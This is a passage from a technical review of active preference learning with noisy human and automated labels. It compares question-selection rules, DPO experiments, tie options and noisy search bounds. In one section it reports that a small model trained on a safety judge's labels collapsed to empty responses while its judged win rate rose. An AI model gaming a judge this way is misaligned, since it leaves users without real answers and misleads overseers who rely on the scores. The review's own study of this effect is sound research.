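Real people's answers seem to contain both kinds of noise. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which participants made 60 kidney decisions a day for ten days, including some repeated pairs. On certain repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. For many participants, the weights that best fit their answers also changed from day to day.

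Lasting changes of mind can do more damage. In another simulation, each person switched to a new set of weights partway through. With 5 features, the Bayesian method overtook random choice again within about 20 questions. With 10 features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 questions. Their later questions still depended on answers that no longer applied.

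Active querying also helped less when the learner assumed the wrong kind of preference. If the person used if-then rules but the learner fitted a weighted sum, the active methods performed marginally better at best. They kept an advantage when only a few features interacted.

### Language models with automated judges

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses an implicit reward, which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. In the online version, the model writes new responses as it trains and a judge labels pairs of them.

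*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether active querying helps here. Its active method keeps the prompts on which the model's wording is least predictable, then selects the pairs of responses to those prompts with the widest gap in implicit reward.

This second step is the opposite of uncertainty sampling because it selects the pairs on which the model is most confident. This avoids near-ties, but surprising labels change the model most, so most correct labels change it little and wrong ones change it a lot. This may be part of why the method gained so little.

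Oh and colleagues used four open models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. They ran each combination three times. The judges were three reward models, ranging from the old and weak DeBERTa to the much stronger Skywork, and three sizes of GPT-5. The study didn't use human annotators or add errors to the labels.

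The judge that labelled the pairs also measured success, by comparing the model's responses before and after DPO. A win rate above 50% therefore shows that the judge prefers the new responses, but it can't reveal the judge's mistakes. To catch those, Oh and colleagues also tracked the models' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Goal and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
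|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| General instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

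Across 27 combinations of goal, judge and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active choice in 10. With GPT-5 judges, random choice won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Active choice led by more than 5 points in only five combinations, and in all five the results of random choice varied very widely between runs, which suggests that some of those runs collapsed.

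A model can collapse while the judge's scores for it improve. When Gemma-2B was trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently scored empty responses as harmless. Relabeling the same pairs with Beaver wouldn't have corrected that error, and neither would choosing different pairs of empty responses.

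Oh and colleagues suggest that active choice may protect fragile models from collapse, as it seems to have done for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, but it doesn't do so reliably. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points of benchmark accuracy under active choice and gained 1.1 under random choice. With Skywork as the judge, two other models lost more than 9 points under both methods.

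Active choice was also slow, taking 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. This matters less when people supply the labels, since three minutes of computing can be minor next to the work of collecting a batch of human judgements. But here the extra time brought little benefit. The study covers only one active method and fairly small models, so a better selection rule might still help.

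### Human labels

Zhao and Jun got a better result for active querying on HH-RLHF, which has human labels. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2, frozen and trained only a linear reward model on top of it, so that differences between methods would come from the choice of pairs. Each method picked 50 pairs at a time. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of training and test pairs.

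Their own rule scores each pair by

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|

In the earlier example, the pair with a gap between 1 and 5 scores −1, and the pair with a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5. Selecting pairs with this rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out human choices than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, which Zhao and Jun attribute to the fact that it does not use the answers already collected. Uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but later nearly matched their rule.

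The advantage also held when the reward models were used to choose responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, they picked the best of eight responses, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Zhao and Jun's rule scored higher than all five alternatives under both larger models at three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

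Labels from a crowd gave a less encouraging result. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, each with both actively chosen and random questions. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the network's weights to 200 directions and updates its estimate and uncertainty after every answer. The tasks were 12 simulated control problems, such as running, navigating a maze and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each learner started with 8 labels and could ask for 60 more.

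Zhou and Biyik used simulated labels, 5 to 15% of which were wrong, and found that the benefit of choosing questions actively depended on the learning method. They scored each learner by how well it predicted new labels over the whole run. Choosing questions by expected information gain raised this score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, and by 0.04 and 0.03 for two other methods. It raised the score by 0.01 for PreferenceEKF and lowered it by 0.02 for dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network, but neither difference was statistically significant.

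Zhou and Biyik then switched to crowdsourced labels for the same kinds of task. All five methods predicted new labels poorly, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. They think this is probably because annotators wanted different things, which a model of a single person's preferences can't represent.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also used human labels for the pen-twirling hand, one of the Adroit tasks. Because those labels were already fixed, they left out the active methods they tested elsewhere. Three ways of learning from the same human labels scored 76, 70 and 4.5 on one dataset. Yang and colleagues attribute the lowest score to that method's need to see the same clips in several comparisons. A poor match between the learner and its data can reduce performance far more than a poor choice of questions.

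### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Source of labels | Number of labels | Did active questions beat random ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four-legged robot | Simulated teacher that can declare ties | 2,000 | Yes, when chosen by uncertainty |
| Keswani and colleagues, response noise | Simulated person | Up to 50 | Yes, with the Bayesian method |
| Keswani and colleagues, preference noise | Simulated person | Up to 50 | Rarely |
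| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Drawn from 10,000 examples per goal | In 10 of 27 comparisons |
| Zhao and Jun | People, one fixed label per pair | Batches of 50 | Yes, with their own rule |
| Zhou and Biyik, simulated labels | Simulated teacher, 5–15% wrong | 60 | For three of five methods |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd labels | Many people | 60 | No |

The kind of noise explains part of the pattern. Active querying did best when errors came from a single person's uncertain answers and worst when the preferences themselves varied. Each question put to a crowd may go to someone with different weights, which resembles Keswani and colleagues' preference noise, so it makes sense that active querying failed in both cases. But a mixture of annotators doesn't always remove the advantage. BAL-PM needed a third fewer labels on summaries judged by many people, perhaps because those labelers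 had shared instructions and agreed with one another fairly often.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters, whether a learner chooses its questions actively or at random. In Zhou and Biyik's simulated tests, active questions added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, but it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used them. PreferenceEKF with random questions was therefore about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. A large gain from active questions can mean that the learner was using its labels badly to begin with. When Zhou and Biyik changed the acquisition rule from information gain to ensemble disagreement or uncertainty sampling, neither of the two best methods gained anything from active questions.

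Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong starting models. They argue that a pretrained language model already has most of the abilities it needs, and that nearly any pair of its responses can teach it the desired style. Yang and colleagues' simulated tests fit this view. Their method learns first from unlabelled behaviour and then from 2,000 comparisons that are not actively chosen. On the four-legged robot it averaged 847 points, against 631 and 603 for two active methods that skipped the first step, and it stayed ahead of them even with 20% of its labels flipped.

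A strong starting model can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Jun's rule and BAL-PM also relied on pretrained language models and beat random choice. Both chose from a fixed pool of pairs, which may contain rare kinds of comparison that random choice easily misses. In online DPO, all the responses come from the current model, so the pairs may be too similar for careful choice to matter much. Another difference is that Zhao and Jun tested the reward model, while Oh and colleagues tested the language model after training. A better reward model doesn't always lead to a better trained model. When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on reward models from their five active methods, the agents performed about equally well.

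The label budget can change which method looks best. On HH-RLHF, a test that stopped early would have favoured D-optimal design over uncertainty sampling. But more labels don't always let uncertainty sampling catch up. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool in which 40 of 100 pairs were close calls with nearly the same feature difference. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing these pairs, and even after 20,000 labels it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap was larger than the margin of error, so uncertainty sampling may still have identified the right winner in many of the unsettled pairs.

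Finally, errors in the test labels hide differences between methods. Suppose a reward model picks the right winner on a share a of the pairs, and a share e of the test labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If a fraction e of the test labels is flipped at random, the measured difference in accuracy between two methods is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. In HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, about 25% of the labels are wrong. A perfect reward model would then score only about 75%, and a true lead of 4 points would be measured as about 2.

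The same problem affects tests based on predicted probabilities, such as Zhou and Biyik's. Guessing 50% on every pair gives an average log-likelihood of −0.69. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, the best achievable average is −0.33, and if 25% are wrong, it is −0.56. The most a model can improve on guessing therefore falls from 0.37 to 0.13, and variation between runs could easily hide a modest benefit from active questions.

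Errors shared by the training and test labels can reverse the ranking of methods, whereas independent errors leave it unchanged on average. If annotators favour longer answers in both sets of labels, the reward model that best learned this bias will get the highest score. An extreme case of this occurred in the experiments with automated judges, when Beaver gave a winning score to a model that had stopped answering.

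## Choosing questions that people can answer reliably

A learner can avoid many wrong labels, rather than having to detect them afterwards, by asking questions that people find easy to answer. This doesn't stop people from lying, and the learner can often already predict the answers to easy questions. A good acquisition rule therefore selects pairs that are easy for the person to compare but whose answers the learner can't yet predict.

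### Volume removal and information gain

Two well-known rules start from a belief, which is a set of hypotheses about the person's weights, each with a probability. After each answer, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Volume removal picks the question that should remove the most probability before the rescaling. It is a softer version of the search that crosses out half the hypotheses with each answer. If the hypotheses give option A an average chance of p, the expected removal is

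1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

With two options, the volume removal score is largest when p is 50%, so volume removal ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling based on the average prediction does.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a choice between two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. Every hypothesis gives each option a 50% chance, so either answer halves the probability of every hypothesis. Rescaling then doubles them all, leaving the belief unchanged. In practice, volume removal works because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at a local optimum instead of a pair of identical options.

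People also give unreliable answers when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a robot has only narrowed someone's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 because a reliable answer would halve the range, but people can't see such a small difference.

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* introduced this form of the rule for preference learning in 2011, under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the entropy of a two-way answer, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is

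H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction)

The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second term measures how unsure the person would be about it, averaged over the learner's hypotheses about what the person wants.

| Chance each hypothesis gives to option A | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% (identical options) | 0.50 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
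| Half 60%, half 40% | 0.50 | 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.50 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0.50 | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| All 90% | 0.18 | 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first four questions the same score, although the answer to the first provides no information and the answer to the fourth rules out half the hypotheses. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both average over the same sample of hypotheses.

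The second term is only as accurate as the learner's model of human error. If people answer 10% of questions incorrectly, the fourth question provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. A learner that doesn't account for these errors will infer too much from each answer.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They simulated 100 users with random weights who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, and they used each rule to choose questions from 500,000 random pairs. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four tasks.

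Questions chosen by information gain drew fewer wrong answers (choices of the lower-reward option) than those chosen by volume removal. The average was 2.8 to 3.5 per run, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Random questions drew only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so much of the difference comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

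Real people also found the information gain questions easier to answer on all three tasks. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a physical robot arm. Each sequence had 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, and participants didn't know which rule had chosen which question. They reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, although the difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. On those two tasks, participants then compared behaviour optimised for the weights learned with each rule, and preferred the information gain result by a statistically significant margin.

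Participants in the study began by ranking the features they cared about, which made consistent answers more likely than in ordinary labelling. The study also didn't include random questions, the usual baseline, so it can't show how much information gain improves on them.

Choosing the best next question doesn't necessarily give the best sequence of questions. The 2019 paper included a proof that this greedy approach comes close to the best sequence, but the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), states that information gain has no such guarantee. The proof needed adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. This property roughly means that a question can't become more valuable after other answers come in.

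Questions also differ in how long they take. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured response times for a task in which people judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds, picking out and labelling the most extreme of four words took 6.5, and ranking four words took 17.3. Ranking needed the fewest questions to train a classifier to 75% accuracy, but selection took slightly less time overall. With simulated annotators, the classifier needed 1,310 labels (about 95 minutes of human time), 468 selections (about 51 minutes) or 191 rankings (about 55 minutes).

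### Why some close calls are worth asking about

When two options are equally good, asking people to choose between them can be very informative if each is better in a different way, but it is almost useless if the options are nearly the same.

Each label adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, where x is the feature difference. Summed over all the weights, this information is p(1 − p) times the squared length of x. The table applies this formula to the toy chatbot model, with its original weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity.

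| Pair | Difference in accuracy and brevity | Chance of preferring the first answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | (0.1, −0.2) | 50% | 0.01 |
| Each better in one way | (3, −6) | 50% | 11.3 |
| First better in both ways | (3, 6) | 92% | 3.4 |

In the middle question, one answer is three points more accurate and the other is six points better on brevity. A person with the toy weights would choose between them at random, but someone with a weight of 0.8 on accuracy would choose the more accurate answer 77% of the time. On the nearly identical pair, the same change in weight raises the chance only from 50% to 51%. A learner can therefore distinguish these two people from a few choices on the middle question, but not from hundreds on the nearly identical pair.

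Information gain also starts to favour close calls as the learner's belief narrows. Early on, a pair's reward gap may be equally likely to be 3 or −3, and asking about that pair gives 0.72 bits. Later, the learner may be choosing between a pair whose gap is 0.3 or −0.3, which gives 0.016 bits, and a pair whose gap is 2.7 or 3.3, which gives 0.003 bits. This may be why information gain avoided wrong answers mainly in the early questions of Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

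Some designs leave out the p(1 − p) factor and use only feature differences. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), whose method also selects which annotator to ask, warns that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, keep the factor in their version of D-optimal design and estimate p with the current reward model.

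Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two sets of chatbot prompts, with responses from three language models. Their two D-optimal rules ranked responses more accurately than the others and varied less between runs. The other rules included uncertainty sampling, a batch version of information gain, and choosing the pair with the widest predicted gap. Both D-optimal rules used the answers already collected, unlike the version that stalled in Zhao and Jun's test.

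Shen and colleagues' experiments used labels from existing reward models, so the results don't show whether people could answer the selected questions reliably. The Fisher calculation assumes that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but when a trade-off is difficult, they may instead follow a habit such as picking the longer answer.

The evidence is better for pairs that are nearly the same. *S-EPOA* (2024) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots, and found that their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward shrank. In *DAPPER* (2025), people judged which of two robot behaviours was closer to a target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours differed enough. Many of the errors on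 very similar pairs might therefore disappear if people didn't have to choose.

### Separating what the learner doesn't know from what people can't decide

Calculating information gain requires a set of hypotheses, but training a large neural network gives only one set of weights. Ensembles are the most common solution. Melo and colleagues train several small networks on top of a frozen language model and treat each network's prediction as one hypothesis. They can calculate the language model's features once and reuse them, so retraining takes little compute.

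Networks trained on the same labels usually agree about familiar pairs but differ on unfamiliar ones. If half of them give option A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The formula splits this into 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the networks, and 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It treats the earlier layers' outputs as fixed features and keeps a range of plausible values only for the final weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those weights, then xᵀΣx is the epistemic uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, and p(1 − p) is the aleatoric variance of the answer. Shen and colleagues use this approach, which is fast enough to choose questions while a user waits. However, it doesn't account for uncertainty about the features, so the learner can be confident and wrong if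 the features leave out something people care about.

Both methods can also waste labels when the learner chooses questions in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that BALD was meant for choosing one question at a time and retraining after each answer, but people often use it to select the highest-scoring questions all at once. If a pool contains 50 near-copies of a question that scores 0.5 bits, their scores add up to 25 bits, although the first few answers would provide most of the information available from the rest.

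Melo and colleagues found that this kind of redundancy was holding back active learning for language models. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score that rewards unfamiliar prompts:

information gain + β × [log D − ψ(n + 1)/d]

Here D is large if few prompts in the whole dataset resemble this one, and n counts the similar prompts already selected. The language model represents each prompt by d numbers, ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets how much variety matters. Each time the learner selects a prompt, n rises for similar prompts and their scores fall. The next question in the batch is therefore likely to be about something else, even though the information gain scores stay fixed until the next retraining.

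This second term also helps when labels are noisy, because it depends only on the prompts and a wrong label can't distort it. However, it doesn't prevent errors in the answers, and people may find unusual prompts hard to judge.

A confident belief in the wrong weights is harder to fix. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) had simulated users demonstrate a task before answering questions. In the driving simulator, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the learner about as much as 30 questions alone. On the robot arm task, three demonstrations worked less well than one because they were poor and concentrated the learner's belief away from the true weights. These runs used volume removal to choose questions, but information gain relies on the learner's belief in the same way.

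Even an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty can lead to questions on the wrong topic. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises BALD for choosing data that is informative about a model's parameters without considering which predictions the model will have to make. A chatbot's reward model might have high uncertainty about how people judge sonnets, but reducing it won't help much if nearly all the chatbot's users ask about tax.

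### Favouring wide quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs in which one response is much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote a response. An ensemble predicted each response's quality with a margin of uncertainty, and the selection rule chose two responses for labelling. A large language model scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions.

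The two new rules differ in how they deal with uncertainty:

- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two random sets of quality scores from the range that the ensemble considers plausible. It takes the best response in one set and the worst in the other.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the widest gap that is still plausible, comparing an optimistic estimate for one response with a pessimistic estimate for the other.

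Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
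| Greatest uncertainty about the winner (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be good (double Thompson sampling) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new rules than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results from the full dataset without active selection.

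Melikidze and colleagues suggest that wide gaps give a less noisy training signal, but the experiment used no human annotators and compared no levels of label error, so it doesn't test whether people label such pairs more accurately. The result for DeltaQwen suggests another explanation, which is that DPO may benefit from a strong contrast between good and bad responses, regardless of how reliable the labels are. DeltaQwen collects no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it produced the highest average for the language model.

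The new rules could also choose from the responses of 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues' wide-gap rule, which gained little over random choice, could choose only from one model's responses.

### Letting people skip or declare a tie

Another way to avoid unreliable answers is to let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with an "about equal" option and a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person notices. If g is A's reward minus B's, then

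P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + g))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is 0, people never declare a tie and the model reduces to the ordinary one. When δ is 1 and the reward gap is 1, they pick the better option 50% of the time, the worse option 12% and "about equal" 38%. Without the tie option, they would pick the worse option 27% of the time.

In the simulations, the option to declare a tie cut wrong answers under information gain from 2.8–3.5 per run to 1.1–1.7. It also sped up learning, and some of that improvement came from the ties themselves, because discarding them slowed learning on three of the four tasks. A tie between two very different alternatives is especially useful because it shows roughly how much of one quality the person would trade for another.

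People differ in how readily they call a tie, so Bıyık and colleagues also tested a learner that wasn't given each user's δ. It learned more slowly than one that was given δ, but still faster than one that forced users to pick a side. However, the simulated users followed the tie model exactly. A real annotator might choose "about equal" to finish sooner, and the learner would then wrongly estimate that the rewards were close.

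A skip is more ambiguous than a tie, because it can mean that the options are too similar or, as with B-Pref's skipping teacher, that neither is any good. Learners usually throw skipped pairs away, but *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose better questions. It places clips on a learned map, moving pairs closer together if the teacher skipped them as too similar and further apart if the teacher chose a winner. It then favours new pairs at distances where the teacher has usually been able to choose, and from those selects the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most.

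Mu and colleagues tested this on nine simulated control tasks, with a teacher that skipped similar pairs. CLARIFY did better than five other methods on all nine tasks at one skip setting, and on eight at a higher one. At the first setting, its agents turned a dial successfully 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the next best method. Some other leads are less certain. On a box-closing task, CLARIFY succeeded 29% of the time and the next best method 8%, but CLARIFY's results had a standard deviation of 16 points between runs.

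### Do easy questions leave fine distinctions unlearned?

A reward model often has to choose between two good responses, and it might learn little about this from pairs that match a good response with a terrible one. Results with DeltaQwen, which always pairs a response from a very small model with one from a much larger model, seem to confirm this. The resulting reward model gained only 10 points, far less than one trained on random pairs.

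But DeltaUCB and MaxMin also favoured wide gaps, and they produced the two best reward models in the table. Unlike DeltaQwen, they drew on all 30 language models, so Melikidze and colleagues blame DeltaQwen's poor result on its lack of variety. A reward model trained only on DeltaQwen's pairs could do well by learning to recognise the larger model's style. The benchmark average doesn't fully settle the question, since a model can improve overall while remaining poor at close calls.

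In a linear model, whether an easy question helps the learner make fine distinctions depends on why it is easy. Suppose one response is three points more accurate and three points briefer than another. Nearly everyone will prefer it, so the label reveals almost nothing about how people trade accuracy against brevity. If it is instead three points more accurate but three points less brief, someone who cares much more about accuracy will also find the choice easy, but their label shows which quality matters more to them. Because a linear model applies the same weights to large and small differences, this label also helps the learner rank responses that differ by only a fraction of a point.

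An easy question can be informative if the hypotheses predict different winners, but its information gain is close to zero if they all predict the same winner with near certainty. DeltaUCB doesn't check for this, so it may keep choosing pairs whose winner was clear from the start.

Real reward models aren't linear, so what a model learns from comparing answers of very different quality may not help it compare answers of similar quality. An excellent answer may be better than a good one because of a subtle point of reasoning that never decides a comparison with a terrible answer. To learn such distinctions, the model needs some close comparisons and a way to handle the labeling errors that come with them.

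## Repeating questions and tolerating contradictions in the search

Choosing easier questions reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and a search that permanently rules out hypotheses can fail after one wrong answer. A learner can reduce this risk by asking each question again, or by keeping hypotheses that contradict some of the answers.

### Asking each question several times

Nowak's simplest noise-tolerant search asks each question R times, takes the majority answer, and then rules out hypotheses as usual. In the earlier ten-question search through 1,024 exchange rates, a 10% error rate left a 35% chance of finding the right one. If the learner asks each question five times, the majority is wrong only when at least three answers are wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. All ten majorities are then right about 92% of the time, but the search takes 50 answers instead of 10.

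When a question is asked five times and the first three answers agree, the last two can't change the majority. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a rule that needs fewer answers, which is to repeat the question only until one option leads by a set margin. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer multiplies the odds that the chosen option is correct by 9, so a lead of two gives odds of 81 to 1.

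| Rule for each of the ten questions | Total answers | Chance of finding the right rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 10 | 35% |
| Majority of three | 30 | 75% |
| Majority of five | 50 | 92% |
| Stop at a lead of two | 24 on average | 88% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 37 on average | 99% |

Repetition gets expensive quickly as errors become more common. At a 30% error rate, the learner has to ask each question 33 times to make the majority as reliable as five answers at 10%. Nowak's guarantee shows the same pattern. If a search takes n questions without noise, and α is the highest error rate on any question, the repeated search succeeds with probability at least

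1 − n e^(−R(1/2 − α)²)

Halving the distance between α and 50% therefore quadruples the repetitions needed. But the formula overestimates the actual number, giving 31 repetitions per question for the 92% success rate that five achieve in the example.

### Keeping hypotheses that contradict an answer

Nowak's better method updates a belief over the hypotheses, as volume removal does, and doesn't deliberately repeat questions. It multiplies a hypothesis's probability by 0.9 if the hypothesis agrees with an answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't. The next question is the one that splits the probability most evenly.

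Suppose again that the true rate is number 300, and that the person wrongly says it is above 512. The first 512 rates keep 10% of the probability instead of being ruled out. The next question asks whether the rate is above about 740, which now has half the probability on each side. The person correctly says no, which raises the share of the first 512 rates to 18%. Two more correct answers raise it to 32% and then 58%, so the next question falls among those rates again, and the learner has recovered without having to detect the error.

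The factors 0.9 and 0.1 reflect an assumed error rate of 10%. Nowak's proof requires the assumed rate to be higher than the true one, so that no answer shifts the probabilities too far. With N hypotheses, the chance of picking a wrong one after n answers is then at most N e^(−λn), where λ depends on both rates and on how evenly the questions can split the hypotheses. This bound applies to a version of the search that sometimes chooses randomly between two neighbouring questions. If 10% of answers are wrong, assuming a rate of 25% gives the best guarantee, a 92% chance of success after 95 answers. The guarantee for repeated questions needs 310 answers. Both figures are pessimistic, but they show that soft updating needs fewer answers.

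All these methods assume that the right hypothesis is on the list. In case it isn't, Nowak proposes dividing the labels into three equal parts. The learner uses one part for the active search and another for random questions, and picks the best hypothesis from each. It uses the last part for random questions on which those two hypotheses disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. With n labels, its expected error is at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate. That margin is 10 percentage points with 300 labels, so the procedure protects against a badly misled search but doesn't guarantee a precise result.

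### How many answers a search needs

Picking one of 1,024 hypotheses takes 10 bits of information. If a share p of answers is wrong, and H(p) is the entropy used in the information gain rule, the number of bits an answer can provide is at most

I(p) = 1 − H(p)

This is called the capacity of a noisy answer. Dividing 10 by it gives roughly how many answers even an ideal search needs.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Answers for 10 bits |
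|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 1,384 |

Near 50%, capacity is proportional to the square of the distance from 50%, so the cost explodes as answers approach coin flips.

The 19 answers at a 10% error rate leave nothing for making sure of the result. Gu and Xu worked out the average number that the best possible search needs if its chance of failure is δ:

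(1 − δ) log₂ N / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

For the example, this formula gives about 20 answers for 92% reliability and 24 for 99%. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists, but they suggest that taking the majority of five uses more than twice as many answers as needed.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, compared adaptive searches, which choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, with searches that fix all questions in advance. For a fixed reliability and the same error rate on every question, the number of answers needed to find a place in an ordered list of K items is proportional to log K with adaptive questions and to K with fixed ones. To find the best of K unordered items, the number grows in proportion to K with adaptive questions and at least as fast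 as K² with fixed ones.

However, people make more errors when two options are close in reward, and a search that narrows down the exchange rate ends up asking about such pairs. At a reward gap of 0.2, where 45% of answers are wrong, it takes about 138 answers to gain one bit of information, so it makes more sense to stop once the remaining possible rates would lead to similar decisions.

### When people repeat the same mistake

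Asking again helps only if the person might answer differently. Someone who believes a false statement in a chatbot's answer will probably prefer that answer every time. If all the errors in the example persist like this, asking each question five times takes 50 answers and still finds the right rate only 35% of the time.

It's hard to tell from repeated answers how many errors are persistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again in 68% of repeated comparisons. Independent errors at a rate of 20% would produce that figure. But a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent, so the true error rate could be much higher.

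Asking other people helps correct for one person's misconceptions, but it helps little with pairs that nearly everyone finds hard. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that majority voting gains nothing if people always get some items right and always get the others wrong. Less extreme differences in difficulty also reduce its value. Suppose that people have a 1% error rate on 80% of pairs and a 46% error rate on the remaining 20%. The average error rate is 10%, and taking the majority of five answers lowers it only to 8.5%, compared with 0.9% if every pair had a 10% error rate. Preference labels probably resemble this case, because people make most of their errors when the two options are close in quality.

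Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, get around persistent errors by asking about other items. They assume that every item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to some ideal point. The learner adds items to a ranking one at a time, in random order, and asks only for comparisons it can't infer from the positions and earlier answers.

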